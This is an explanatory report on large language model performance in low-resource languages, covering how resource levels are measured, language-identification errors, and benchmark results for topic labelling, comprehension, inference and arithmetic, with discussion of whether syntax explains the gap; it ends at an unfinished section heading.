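# How large language models perform on low-resource languages, and how much syntax explains the gap

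## What counts as a low-resource language and what each kind of task demands

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data for training language models, regardless of how many people speak it. Labelled data means examples that people have marked with the right answer, such as news stories sorted by subject. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives Swahili and Burmese as examples. It adds that the text that does exist is often of poor quality and unrepresentative of the language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text, and most work worse in these languages than in English.

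How much worse models perform on low-resource languages depends on the task. A common claim is that performance drops little on lexical and topic tasks, where recognising a few content words is enough, and drops most where syntax matters. This is plausible, because a model trained on only a little text in a language may well learn the word for "fish" long before it learns which verb ending goes with it.

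*XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) made an early form of the claim that syntax explains the gap. It is a benchmark (a standard set of tests) with nine tasks in 40 languages. Models that matched people on many tasks in English did much worse in other languages, "particularly on syntactic and sentence retrieval tasks". Sentence retrieval means finding the sentence in another language that has the same meaning, so syntax was not the only weakness. *XTREME-R* (2021) traced part of the remaining gap to the test itself, because the models had learned each task only from English examples, which favours English. Models trained on examples in the language being tested scored more evenly across languages. Both studies used older models that researchers train separately for each task, so the findings may not hold for models that follow instructions.

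The claim can be tested. If it is right, models should lose more performance on tasks that depend more on grammar, and much less on tasks that are hard for other reasons, such as arithmetic.

### Measuring how much a language has

Researchers don't agree on what makes a language "low-resource". *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found criteria based on money and politics, the availability of speakers and experts, data and software, and a community's say over what gets built. A lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, at 39.8%, while a lack of online text accounted for 6.9%. In machine translation, the label depends on the amount of parallel text, meaning the same sentences in both languages, according to the survey *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021). A language with plenty of text can therefore still be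 part of a low-resource pair. There is no fixed threshold for how much parallel text a pair needs to avoid the label.

The best-known classification comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They placed 2,485 languages on two axes. For labelled data they counted datasets in two catalogues, those of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association. For unlabelled data they counted Wikipedia pages. Each dataset counts as one unit, whatever its size. Six groups emerged:

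| Class | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "Left-Behinds" | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, "Scraping-Bys" | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, "Hopefuls" | A few labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3, "Rising Stars" | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
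| 4, "Underdogs" | Very much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, "Winners" | Plenty of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The number of speakers does not explain which class a language falls into. Joshi and colleagues compare two official languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers. The one with more speakers has two million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets, while the other has 5,500 articles and two datasets. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models available for each language on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Speaker numbers accounted for only about 30% of the variation. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with some 31 million.

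Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) also call the classes stale, because they predate current models and under-rate several languages. Their benchmark, *M-GATE*, covers 30 languages and uses the classes only as a secondary check. *M-GATE* relies partly on a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in training data. In a crawl from 2026, English has 41% of the pages and Fijian 0.0001%. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but only 0.010% of the pages, largely because people in the Philippines use so much English online.

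A third measure is how much text remains after cleaning. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) took 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024, sorted the pages by language, and removed duplicates and junk. The table lists their totals alongside the speaker numbers and page shares from Burkert and colleagues.

| Language | Speakers | Share of Common Crawl pages | Cleaned text | Cleaned documents |
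|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 85 million | 0.049% | 36.97 GB | 5.5 million |
| Tagalog (Filipino in FineWeb2) | 80 million | 0.010% | 8.13 GB | 2.3 million |
| Khmer | 17 million | 0.009% | 8.70 GB | 1.6 million |
| Basque | 0.75 million | 0.049% | 4.30 GB | 1.6 million |
| Icelandic | 0.37 million | 0.038% | 10.27 GB | 3.0 million |

Basque has nearly five times Tagalog's share of pages but about half as much cleaned text. Tamil ties with Basque on pages but has more than three times as many cleaned documents. Some of this mismatch comes from comparing one crawl with eleven years of crawls, and some from language labels, since Filipino is the standardised national form of Tagalog. Size in gigabytes is also misleading, because the usual encoding uses three bytes for a Khmer letter and one for most Latin letters. This is why Khmer is ahead of Filipino in gigabytes but well behind it in documents.

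The measured size of a language's corpus also depends on the collection. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) reports between 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion tokens of Basque text in four public collections. Tokens are the pieces, often shorter than a word, into which a model splits text. The paper's own collection holds 5,000 times as much English as Basque, whereas the Common Crawl shares give a ratio of about 840 to one. Part of that difference arises because Oepen, Arefev and colleagues removed duplicates across the whole Basque collection, but only within each crawl for English.

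### Errors in identifying the language

Page shares and cleaned corpora both depend on a program that guesses the language of each page. Burkert and colleagues warn that the program behind their shares probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, including Khmer, Tigrinya, Assamese and Dzongkha. *CommonLID* (2026) tested eight such programs and found that they still perform poorly for many languages, especially on messy web text.

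Overcounting can be worse, and simple arithmetic shows why. Let x be the language's true share of the web, let recall be the fraction of its pages that the program finds, and let the false positive rate be the fraction of all other pages that it wrongly assigns to the language. Then the fraction of the collected pages that really are in the language is:

precision = (x × recall) / (x × recall + (1 − x) × false positive rate)

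A language identification program with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of one in a thousand would look excellent on a balanced test. But if only one web page in 100,000 is in the target language, the program's precision on the web is below 1%, because there are about 100,000 times as many pages it could wrongly label as that language.

Penedo and colleagues' pipeline at first labeled two terabytes of text as Dagbani, a language of Ghana with around a million native speakers, but most of it was English and German. The filter meant to catch such errors looked for common Dagbani words, but its word list came from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had pasted in untranslated English articles. Filtering with a cleaned list removed more than 99% of the text. The pasted articles also suggest that Wikipedia page counts are an unreliable measure of a language's resources. Filtering helped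 less with Moroccan Arabic. Native speakers judged fewer than 2% of sampled documents to be in the language, and filtering raised that to about 4%, yet the published corpus lists 7.74 GB as Moroccan Arabic. In HPLT 3.0, speakers who checked the Bosnian sample found that roughly 70% was in another language, mostly Serbian.

Correctly labelled text may still come from a narrow range of sources. In FineWeb2, 70% of the 1,868 language-script combinations have more than half their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A model can learn a lot of grammar from scripture, but not how people write for everyday purposes, such as complaining to a phone company.

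All the measures agree on the extremes, with English rich in resources and Fijian poor, but the order in the middle depends on the measure. It is therefore safer to compare resource tiers, which group languages with similar amounts of training text, than languages ranked close together. Assigning tiers also takes judgement. Khmer, Kyrgyz and Tagalog have almost the same share of Common Crawl, but Burkert and colleagues put Khmer in their middle tier because it is Cambodia's sole national language and has good digital support. They put the other two in the lowest tier and acknowledge that other divisions would be reasonable. Boundaries differ between studies, so a "low-resource" average in one may include languages classed as better resourced in another.

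### How models learn and how researchers test them

A language model processes text as tokens. A common English word is usually one token, but a word from a language that is rare in the training text may be split into several, and the splitting can itself cause errors. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text and is adjusted to make the correct token more probable. For example, it should learn that "fish" is more likely than "Tuesday" after "We cooked the". It learns a language by picking up whatever helps with prediction, without being given a dictionary or a grammar.

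A base model has only been pretrained to continue text, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions. A post-trained model, the kind used in chatbots, is a base model trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Post-training also differs between languages. Burkert and colleagues reserve their top tier for languages to which every leading laboratory devotes specific post-training and evaluation. They therefore keep Korean and Arabic in that tier, even though Czech and Indonesian have more web pages.

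In zero-shot testing, the model gets an instruction without solved examples, such as "Which of these seven topics fits this sentence?" Few-shot testing adds some solved examples to the prompt to show the model the task and the expected form of answer. A fine-tuned baseline is a smaller model trained on labelled examples of that one task. If it does well where a large model fails, the language has enough material for the task, and the problem is the large model or the way it was prompted. Older papers, including XTREME, use "zero-shot" for a model that is trained on the task in English and then tested in another language without labelled examples in that language, so their scores are not comparable with those of a prompted chatbot.

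### What grammar contributes to a sentence

Fijian has about 350,000 speakers and sits in the lowest of the three tiers that Burkert and colleagues use. A linguist working for them supplied a sentence that, in its correct form, runs as follows:

| Keitou | sa | kania | na | ika | ka | siwa | e na | mataka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| we (a few of us, not you) | aspect marker | eat (something) | the | fish | which | caught | in the | morning |

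The translation is "We ate the fish that was caught in the morning."

Syntax is the set of rules for combining words into sentences. Here it makes *keitou* the eater and *ika* the thing eaten, and it attaches *ka siwa* to the fish, so that the fish is what somebody caught. Morphology concerns the forms of single words. The Fijian verb "eat" has the form *kana* when no object follows ("we are eating") and *kania* when somebody eats something in particular. Agreement is the rule that one word's form must match another's, as in English "she eats" but "they eat". The Fijian verb changes with its object rather than its subject, so *na ika* requires *kania*. Linguists call this transitivity marking rather than agreement, but in both cases the right form of one word depends on another word in the sentence.

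The version that the linguist wrote as a test item had *kana* instead. An English gloss hides the mistake completely.

Four tasks can use this one sentence, and they ask for very different things.

When the task is to name a text's topic, a model that knows the words for "fish", "eat" and "catch" can choose "food" over "politics" without using word order or distinguishing *kana* from *kania*.

Grammar shows who did what to whom, but a model can often work this out from the content words alone. Given "people", "eat" and "fish", it can guess that the people are eating the fish, because that is more common than the reverse. That guess becomes unreliable if "fish" is replaced with "shark". A comprehension question tests syntax only when the content words allow more than one plausible reading, and many test questions do not meet that condition.

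**Judging correctness** depends on a word's ending and how it relates to the noun after it. Content words don't help, because the right and wrong versions contain the same ones.

**Producing the sentence.** A model that translates the English into Fijian must find all the words, put them in order and choose *kania* without any Fijian text to work from. Free writing is a little easier because the model can avoid constructions it has not mastered, whereas a translation has to express what the original says.

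A task is syntax-heavy if nobody can do it from the content words alone, because the answer depends on word order, endings or agreement. Correctness judgements are syntax-heavy, topic labelling is not, and comprehension may be, depending on the question. Translation is syntax-heavy but also needs a large vocabulary, so a bad translation is weak evidence about syntax.

### Understanding, judging and producing

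The label "syntax-heavy" often covers three separate demands: using grammar to understand a sentence, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and producing correct forms. A model may meet one and fail another. Burkert and colleagues describe models that write Finnish like a native speaker yet accept a Finnish sentence that breaks vowel harmony, the rule that a suffix's vowels must fit those of the word it attaches to. Similarly, a model could write *kania* correctly every time and still answer "no errors" when shown *kana na ika*.

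One reason is that, besides knowing the form, the model has to interpret the question, apply the tester's standard, and give a yes or no answer. If the training text contains a mistake often enough, the model may treat it as normal. Researchers can avoid asking the question by measuring which sentence in a minimal pair the model assigns a higher probability. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one form, one grammatical and the other not, such as the two versions of the Fijian sentence. A model that assigns a higher probability to the version with *kania* has some grasp of the rule, even if it answers incorrectly when asked.

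Another kind of task tests knowledge of facts about a grammar. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, turned a linguistic atlas of 192 features into multiple-choice questions, such as whether a language puts adjectives before or after nouns. Models did best on questions about vocabulary, and they did better on languages with more digital resources. These results are only weak support for the claim, because a model could learn the position of Fijian adjectives from an English description without being able to read Fijian. Most fluent speakers of any language would also do badly on such a quiz.

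Tasks also differ in the reasoning they require. To solve a word problem about dividing a catch of fish, a model must read Fijian and then calculate, and a calculation error can make the answer wrong just as a misread verb can. Inference tasks, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, can depend on a negation, on common knowledge about fishing, or on both.

The form of the answer also varies by task. Topic labelling usually asks for one item from a short list. Tagging asks for a grammatical label on every word, in order, so a model that skips a word can mislabel the rest of the line. Even one-word answers can have formatting problems. Burkert and colleagues asked their grammar question in English and requested "Yes" or "No"; when they gave the instruction in the language being tested, more of the replies were in a form their software could not read. Guessing earns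 half marks on a balanced yes/no test but almost nothing on a translation. One-word topic labels and translated paragraphs differ in grammar, vocabulary, length and format, so if a study finds a larger loss on the paragraphs, that loss cannot be attributed to syntax alone.

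## Testing topic, sentiment and intent labelling

In a labelling test, a model reads a text and chooses a label from a fixed list. The label may name the text's topic, its sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) or the writer's intent, such as reporting a lost bank card. Researchers usually give the instruction and the labels in English, so the model has to understand the language being tested but not write it.

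### How SIB-200 works

*SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests topic labelling in 205 languages and dialects. Its sentences come from Flores-200, a collection of English sentences that professional translators put into about 200 languages. Four English speakers labelled 2,009 of the English sentences, and each translation has the same label as its original. Scores are easy to compare because every language has the same sentences, but translated sentences can differ from what native speakers would write.

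Even in English, the four annotators agreed only moderately on the labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two of them labelled "The major organ of the circulatory system is the heart, which pumps the blood" as science, and two as health. The team settled such ties and dropped rare topics, along with "nature", which overlapped too much with science and geography. That left 1,004 sentences, 204 of them in the test set, and seven labels: science/technology, travel, politics, sports, health, entertainment and geography.

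The simplest score is accuracy, the share of texts that get the right label. Random guessing among seven labels scores about 14%. But a quarter of the test sentences are about science or technology, so a model that always picks that label scores 25%.

Macro-F1 is harder to inflate in this way. For each label, F1 combines precision (how many of the model's uses of the label are right) with recall (how many of the label's texts it finds):

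F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores across all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A model that always answers "science/technology" has 25% precision and 100% recall on that label, which gives an F1 of 40%. Its F1 is zero on the other six labels, so its macro-F1 is below 6%.

A score of 85% on 204 sentences in one language has a margin of error of about five points, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

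### Results on SIB-200

In the original zero-shot tests, GPT-4 scored 76.6% in English and averaged 48.7% across 21 language families. It scored below 70% in 132 languages. XLM-R, an older and much smaller model pretrained on 100 languages, scored 92.1% in English and 75.9% on average after fine-tuning on SIB-200's training sentences. Even when fine-tuned on English sentences alone, it scored below 70% in only 81 languages.

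GPT-4 probably did worse partly because of the prompt, which began "Is this a piece of news regarding" and then listed the topics, so it reads like a yes-or-no question. In Basque, GPT-4 scored 53.1% and the fine-tuned XLM-R scored 89.2%, so the Basque sentences could be classified. In the Nilotic languages of East Africa, GPT-4 scored 10.1%, which is below random guessing and suggests that many of its replies were not valid labels.

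Later models score much higher. *mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used a clearer prompt that ended by asking for only the category, and GPT-4o averaged 80.6% over all the languages. Both the model and the prompt changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The table gives average topic accuracy by region.

| Region | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, northern and southern Europe | 85.1% | 87.5% | 88.2% |
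| Eastern Europe | 85.0% | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| Western and central Asia | 85.3% | 86.8% | 87.7% |
| East Asia | 85.0% | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| South Asia | 81.5% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| South-east Asia | 75.8% | 80.9% | 84.5% |
| Americas and Oceania | 69.5% | 80.5% | 82.9% |
| Africa | 59.9% | 69.6% | 74.9% |

Gemini's regional averages outside Africa are within six points of each other, but its African average is 13 points below its western European one. The figure for the Americas and Oceania may overstate its performance there, because SIB-200 includes few of those regions' indigenous languages.

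Scores also differ greatly among African languages. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, compared GPT-4o's topic scores in 14 of them with the amount of text each has in FineWeb2. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly. Swahili scored highest and Wolof lowest. Fourteen languages are too few to establish how strong the link is, but one would expect languages with more text to score higher.

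Fewer tests cover intent, and many of them consist of translated English requests. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026), a survey, describes an alternative, Injongo, which covers 16 African languages and is meant to avoid the Western focus of translated data. The best models now do well on intent too. In the AfroBench tests, GPT-4.1's average over 14 African languages was within five points of its English score on both intent and topic.

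### Sentiment and topics in South Slavic parliaments

*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) tested models on parliamentary speeches in English, Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian. The sentiment task had three labels and the topic task had 22. The table shows English's lead, in macro-F1 points, over the average of the other three languages.

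| Model | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 | 5 | 7 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 5 | 7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen 3 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7 | 3 |

The gaps are small even for LLaMA 3.3, whose developer lists eight supported languages, none of them South Slavic. A small gap does not always mean that a model labels well, since GPT-3.5-Turbo has the smallest gap on topics but was among the weakest models overall. The speeches come from different parliaments and are not translations of one text, so some of the gap may reflect differences in what the politicians discussed.

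These results do not apply to most African languages, which are much less well resourced than Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian and together make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2.

### Why labels survive weak grammar

Shuffling the words of the sentence about the heart gives "blood the pumps system which major the heart of is organ circulatory the the". This is no longer English, but "blood", "heart" and "circulatory" are enough to show that the topic isn't travel or sports. Whether it belongs under science or health is unclear in either word order. Names and loanwords make the task even easier, since a reader who knows no Swahili can guess the topic of a sentence that mentions FIFA.

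The simplest classifier that Adelani and colleagues tested had no pretraining in any language and used only single words and sequences of up to three words. After training on 701 labelled sentences per language, it scored 59.9% in English, 61.3% on average in the Atlantic-Congo family, which includes Swahili and Yoruba, and 58.6% in Nilotic languages. The task is therefore about equally hard in all of them for a classifier without pretraining. The large gaps between languages appear with pretrained models, which were trained on far more text in some languages than in others.

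Models can label text well in a language even if they saw little of it in pretraining. XLM-R scored above 80% in almost every language with at least 0.1 GB of pretraining text, and more than 1 GB brought little further gain. Models can also cope with unusual spelling. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) used 75 SIB-200 sentences in Piedmontese, a regional language of Italy, and found scores comparable to, though somewhat below, those for better-resourced languages. Words that resemble Italian or French ones probably helped.

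Older experiments on English measured the role of word order directly. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, took classifiers built on BERT, a model from before the era of chatbots, and similar models. They kept the texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly, shuffled the words of one sentence in each, and ran the classifiers again. Because each task had two equally common answers, they measured sensitivity to word order as:

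sensitivity = (100 − accuracy after shuffling) / (100 − 50)

A score of 0 means that shuffling made no difference, and 1 means that it reduced accuracy to chance. For sentiment in film reviews, accuracy after shuffling was 84%, giving a sensitivity of 0.32. For judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 50.7%, giving a sensitivity of 0.99. One classifier still rated "the film thrilling performances are 's" positive with full confidence. Pham and colleagues estimated that the single most important word was enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the reviews.

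Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, shuffled the words much earlier, in the pretraining text, and then fine-tuned the model on normal sentences. Its accuracy on sentiment was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for a model with normal pretraining. On grammar judgements, it scored 0.31, compared with 0.52 for the normally pretrained model, although these scores varied widely between runs. The grammar score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure for yes/no judgements on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

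*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) objects that a model trained on shuffled text still picks up some word order, partly because shuffling whole words leaves the pieces of each word side by side. The objection is fair, but Sinha and colleagues also trained a model with no information about position, and it reached 83.2% on sentiment.

Sentiment does depend on word order in some sentences. "The plot is not dull but thrilling" and "the plot is not thrilling but dull" contain the same words but have opposite meanings. Such sentences are too rare in film reviews to lower the average much.

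Neither experiment tested topic labelling, and both used only English, which has few word endings. Shuffling also leaves every ending attached to its word. The experiments therefore show that many labels stay the same when word order is lost, but they provide little evidence about a model that fails to recognise a familiar word because it has an unfamiliar ending.

### Where labelling fails

Models label text very poorly when they have seen almost nothing of its language or script. A fine-tuned XLM-R scored 24.6% on Santali, an Indian language with its own alphabet, which is no better than answering "science/technology" every time. A model built for Indian languages reached 65.5%. Adelani and colleagues also found that further training on African languages raised scores on average, but not for languages such as N'Ko, whose script the model's tokenizer did not cover. Without tokens for a script,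 the model cannot distinguish its words, so extra text does not help.

Results in Amharic show that the model, rather than the language, can be the cause of failure. Azime and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled topics in Amharic about as well as in English. But *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of only about 20% in Amharic for Ministral-3, an open model with 14 billion parameters. *Kakugo* (2026), a study of small models, reports 26.4% in Amharic and 85.6% in Bengali for the same model before any extra training.

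Long lists of similar labels cause a different kind of error. A speech about deporting convicted criminals could go under "immigration" or "law and crime", and the right answer depends on the labelling guidelines as much as on the speech. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues found that most large models beat the fine-tuned baseline on sentiment, where people roughly agree what "negative" means. On topics, the baseline beat most of the large models because it had learned from thousands of examples how the guidelines separate one topic from another. Some models also made up labels. In another of the study's tests, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 did so for 8% of the news articles.

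Hate speech is harder still to label, because the same words can be an insult, a joke between friends or a quotation. *Do Large Language Models Speak All Languages Equally?* (Hasan, Tarannum and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on English social media posts and on versions of them in Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.8% in English to 64.7% in Hindi, 55.3% in Bangla and 54.0% in Urdu. Even in English, its macro-F1 was only 62.5%, so it did badly on some labels.

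The size of these losses is uncertain. Google's translation software produced the test posts, nobody checked them in full, and a slur translated literally may no longer be a slur. GPT-4 also gave no usable answer for many of the Bangla and Urdu posts, and the study counted those as errors. Gemini Pro labelled sentiment as well in all three languages as in English, on posts translated by the same software. A large loss on hate speech is therefore not good evidence of weak grammar, or even of weak vocabulary.

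### Training small classifiers on model-written examples

Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, tested whether a model is better at labelling text in a low-resource language than at writing it. Of their 11 languages, they counted Azerbaijani, Romanian, Slovenian, Telugu and Welsh as low-resource, Hebrew, Indonesian, Swahili and Thai as medium, and English and German as high. This grouping puts Romanian below Swahili, which few other studies would do.

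The researchers showed LLaMA-3 70B ten human-labelled examples and had it write 200 new ones for each label. The same model then screened out bad examples, such as those in the wrong language. They trained smaller models on the rest and compared these with LLaMA-3 70B labelling the test texts zero-shot.

On average, the small models overtook the large one with as few as 50 examples. With the full set, fine-tuned XLM-R led it by about 13 points in the low-resource languages and 5 to 6 in English and German. The advantage depended heavily on the task:

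| Task | Small models compared with LLaMA-3 70B |
|---|---|
| Sentiment (2 labels) | Fine-tuned XLM-R never overtook it |
| Topic (SIB-200, 7 labels) | Up to 5 points ahead in low- and medium-resource languages, not ahead in high-resource ones |
| Intent (10 labels) | Up to 40 points ahead in low-resource languages, up to 30 in high-resource ones |

With up to about 100 fine-tuning examples, it made little difference whether they were human-labelled or model-written. With 400, the human-labelled examples gave scores up to 10 points higher in low- and medium-resource languages, because the model-written ones were less varied.

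The results count against the belief that models classify better than they generate, but the comparison was uneven because the large model saw ten labelled examples before generating text and none before labelling. The lead of up to 30 points on intent in English and German also suggests that much of the benefit came from learning how the labels work rather than learning the language.

The results also don't show that LLaMA-3 writes good Telugu or Welsh. A topic classifier can learn from a training example with wrong word endings and odd word order, as long as the content words are right.

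## Testing reading comprehension, knowledge and reasoning

A model can often label a text's topic from a few familiar words, but answering a question about the text usually requires it to work out how the words relate, and sometimes to know a fact or do a calculation. Most of these tests require only a letter, a number or a short phrase as an answer, so they measure how well a model understands a language without making it write in that language.

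### The main formats

In a passage test, the model reads a short text and answers a question about it. Belebele has the same 900 questions, each with four possible answers, in 122 language variants, including some languages in more than one script or dialect. The passages come from Flores-200, so their content is also the same in every language, as in SIB-200.

Knowledge tests have questions but no passage to read. Many derive from MMLU, a large set of English exam questions on subjects from law to microeconomics. Global MMLU provides these questions in 42 languages and marks the questions that depend on knowledge of a particular culture. MMLU-ProX translates a harder version into 29 languages, with up to ten options instead of four, which lowers the expected score from random guessing from 25% to about 10%.

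In an inference test, the model labels whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If the first sentence is "The children caught three fish", then "Nobody caught anything" contradicts it, and "The children like fish" does neither. Random guessing gets about 33% of the answers right.

Arithmetic tests usually consist of school word problems with a number as the answer, so a model that guesses scores close to zero. The answer can also depend on grammar, since Ana ends up with fewer fish if she gives three to Ben than if Ben gives three to her.

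### IrokoBench and the models of 2024

Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024), in *IrokoBench*, tested inference, knowledge and arithmetic on the same models. Professional translators put 600 sentence pairs, 500 knowledge questions and 250 word problems into African languages, mostly from English but from French for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof. GPT-4o did best, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Task | English | Average of 16 African languages | Swahili | Wolof | Ewe |
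|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 89.2 | 64.3 | 71.5 | 52.7 | 45.0 |
| Knowledge | 87.4 | 60.0 | 77.4 | 37.8 | 33.6 |
| Arithmetic | 84.0 | 52.6 | 78.8 | 28.0 | 8.8 |

Across the three tasks, GPT-4o averaged 86.9% in English and 59.0% in the African languages. The gap is 28 percentage points, or about a third of the English score, although the paper describes it as up to 28%. Weaker models had larger gaps. Gemma 2 27B, the best open model, fell from 76.3% to 37.1%.

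On average, scores fell most on arithmetic, which doesn't fit well with the claim that losses are concentrated in syntax-heavy tasks. But which tasks had the larger losses depends on the language. In Swahili, GPT-4o lost only five points on arithmetic but 18 on inference. In Ewe, it could solve almost none of the arithmetic word problems. One likely reason is that a model gets the wrong answer if it misses one quantity, or who gave what to whom, but can solve the problem almost as well as in English if it reads the language well enough.

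The form of the answer also matters. GPT-4o's score fell only from 88% to 75% on the knowledge test's multiple-choice questions in elementary mathematics. The option of guessing explains part of the difference from the word problems, which are also nearly three times as long on average. The losses were much larger in geography, from 93% to 56%, and in microeconomics, from 98% to 54%. Numbers look the same in many languages, but a model has to recognise the local term for "demand" or "river basin", so these large losses may come from vocabulary as much as from grammar.

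The Lingala inference scores probably reflect a fault in the test. Every model in the paper's language-by-language results scored between 32% and 34%, which is chance level, and translating the sentences into English did not help. Yet GPT-4o answered 61% of the knowledge questions and 51% of the word problems correctly in Lingala. A model that can do that should do better than chance on inference, so some sentence pairs or labels may be mismatched. Leaving Lingala out raises GPT-4o's inference average by two points.

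A fine-tuned baseline shows that the inference task was feasible in most of the other languages. Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned AfroXLMR-76L, a small model pretrained on African languages, on about 400,000 English sentence pairs. It averaged 65.7%, slightly above GPT-4o, and reached 58.3% in Ewe.

These scores date from 2024 and are each model's best result from five prompts. The choice of prompt could matter a great deal. GPT-4o averaged 60.0% on knowledge with its best prompt but 54.8% across all five.

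### Changing only the language of the passage

More recent models still lose accuracy when they read languages other than English. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) tested five models on the same articles in 18 languages. The questions, reference answers and replies were always in English, so scores didn't depend on how well a model writes the other languages. The articles came from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose human translators work in many languages with little other published text.

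The study scored the answers by token-F1, which applies the F1 formula to words. Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "sold every fish" and the model writes "sold all fish", two of the three words match and the score is 0.67, although the meaning is the same. A token-F1 of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half the answers are right.

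On the harder open-ended questions, the models averaged 0.456 when they read the article in English. In 16 other languages, most of them low-resource, they scored an average of 0.077 lower, or about 17%. They scored 0.061 lower in Portuguese, a well-resourced language used for comparison, so the additional loss in the 16 languages was only 0.016.

| Model | Average loss compared with English | Average loss compared with Portuguese |
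|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.062 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.078 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.084 | 0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.101 | 0.022 |

Some of the loss probably comes from the scoring, since it would be surprising if current models understood Portuguese that much worse than English. The reference answers came from the English article, so a model that reads that article can copy its wording. A model that reads the Portuguese version has to choose its own English words and loses marks whenever it picks a synonym. Measures that allow for synonyms reduced this penalty but did not remove the gap. Comparing low-resource languages with Portuguese rather than English therefore gives a better idea of how much they lose.

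Losses varied widely around the average. Compared with Portuguese, the models scored 0.059 lower in Ayacucho Quechua, 0.048 lower in Aymara and 0.043 lower in Fon, a language of Benin, but 0.016 higher in Swahili. They tended to lose more in languages from the lower classes of Joshi and colleagues, with a rank correlation of −0.59 between class and loss.

Even these figures may overstate how well the models read, because the models can answer some questions without the article. When da Silva and Eicher removed it for 36 questions, four of the models still scored 0.285. Adding the article in English raised the score by 0.147, compared with 0.090 in Swahili, 0.026 in Aymara and only 0.006 in Fon. The Fon article therefore gave the models only about 4% of the benefit of the English one, although their Fon score in the main test was about 77% of their English score. Thirty-six questions are too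 few for precise figures, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the models got almost nothing from the Fon text.

The choice of texts may also inflate the models' scores, since religious writing makes up much of the training text in many low-resource languages. When the study repeated the test with three of the models on Flores-200 passages, the losses were larger, reaching 0.300 in Fon. The questions and text lengths also differed, so the subject matter may not be the only cause.

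After the researchers put the scores on a common scale, the loss was 0.75 on questions about a stated detail, 0.81 on questions that required rearranging information from the text, and only 0.35 on questions about an article's purpose. They had instead predicted larger losses on questions that demand deeper understanding. A model can often work out an article's purpose from its general subject, much as it can choose a topic label, but it cannot find a date or a reason that way. The scoring may also contribute, since copying the English wording helps most when the answer is a stated detail.

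These tests don't separate grammar from vocabulary. A model that misses a detail in an Aymara text may have misread a verb ending or not known a word.

### Questions about who did what to whom

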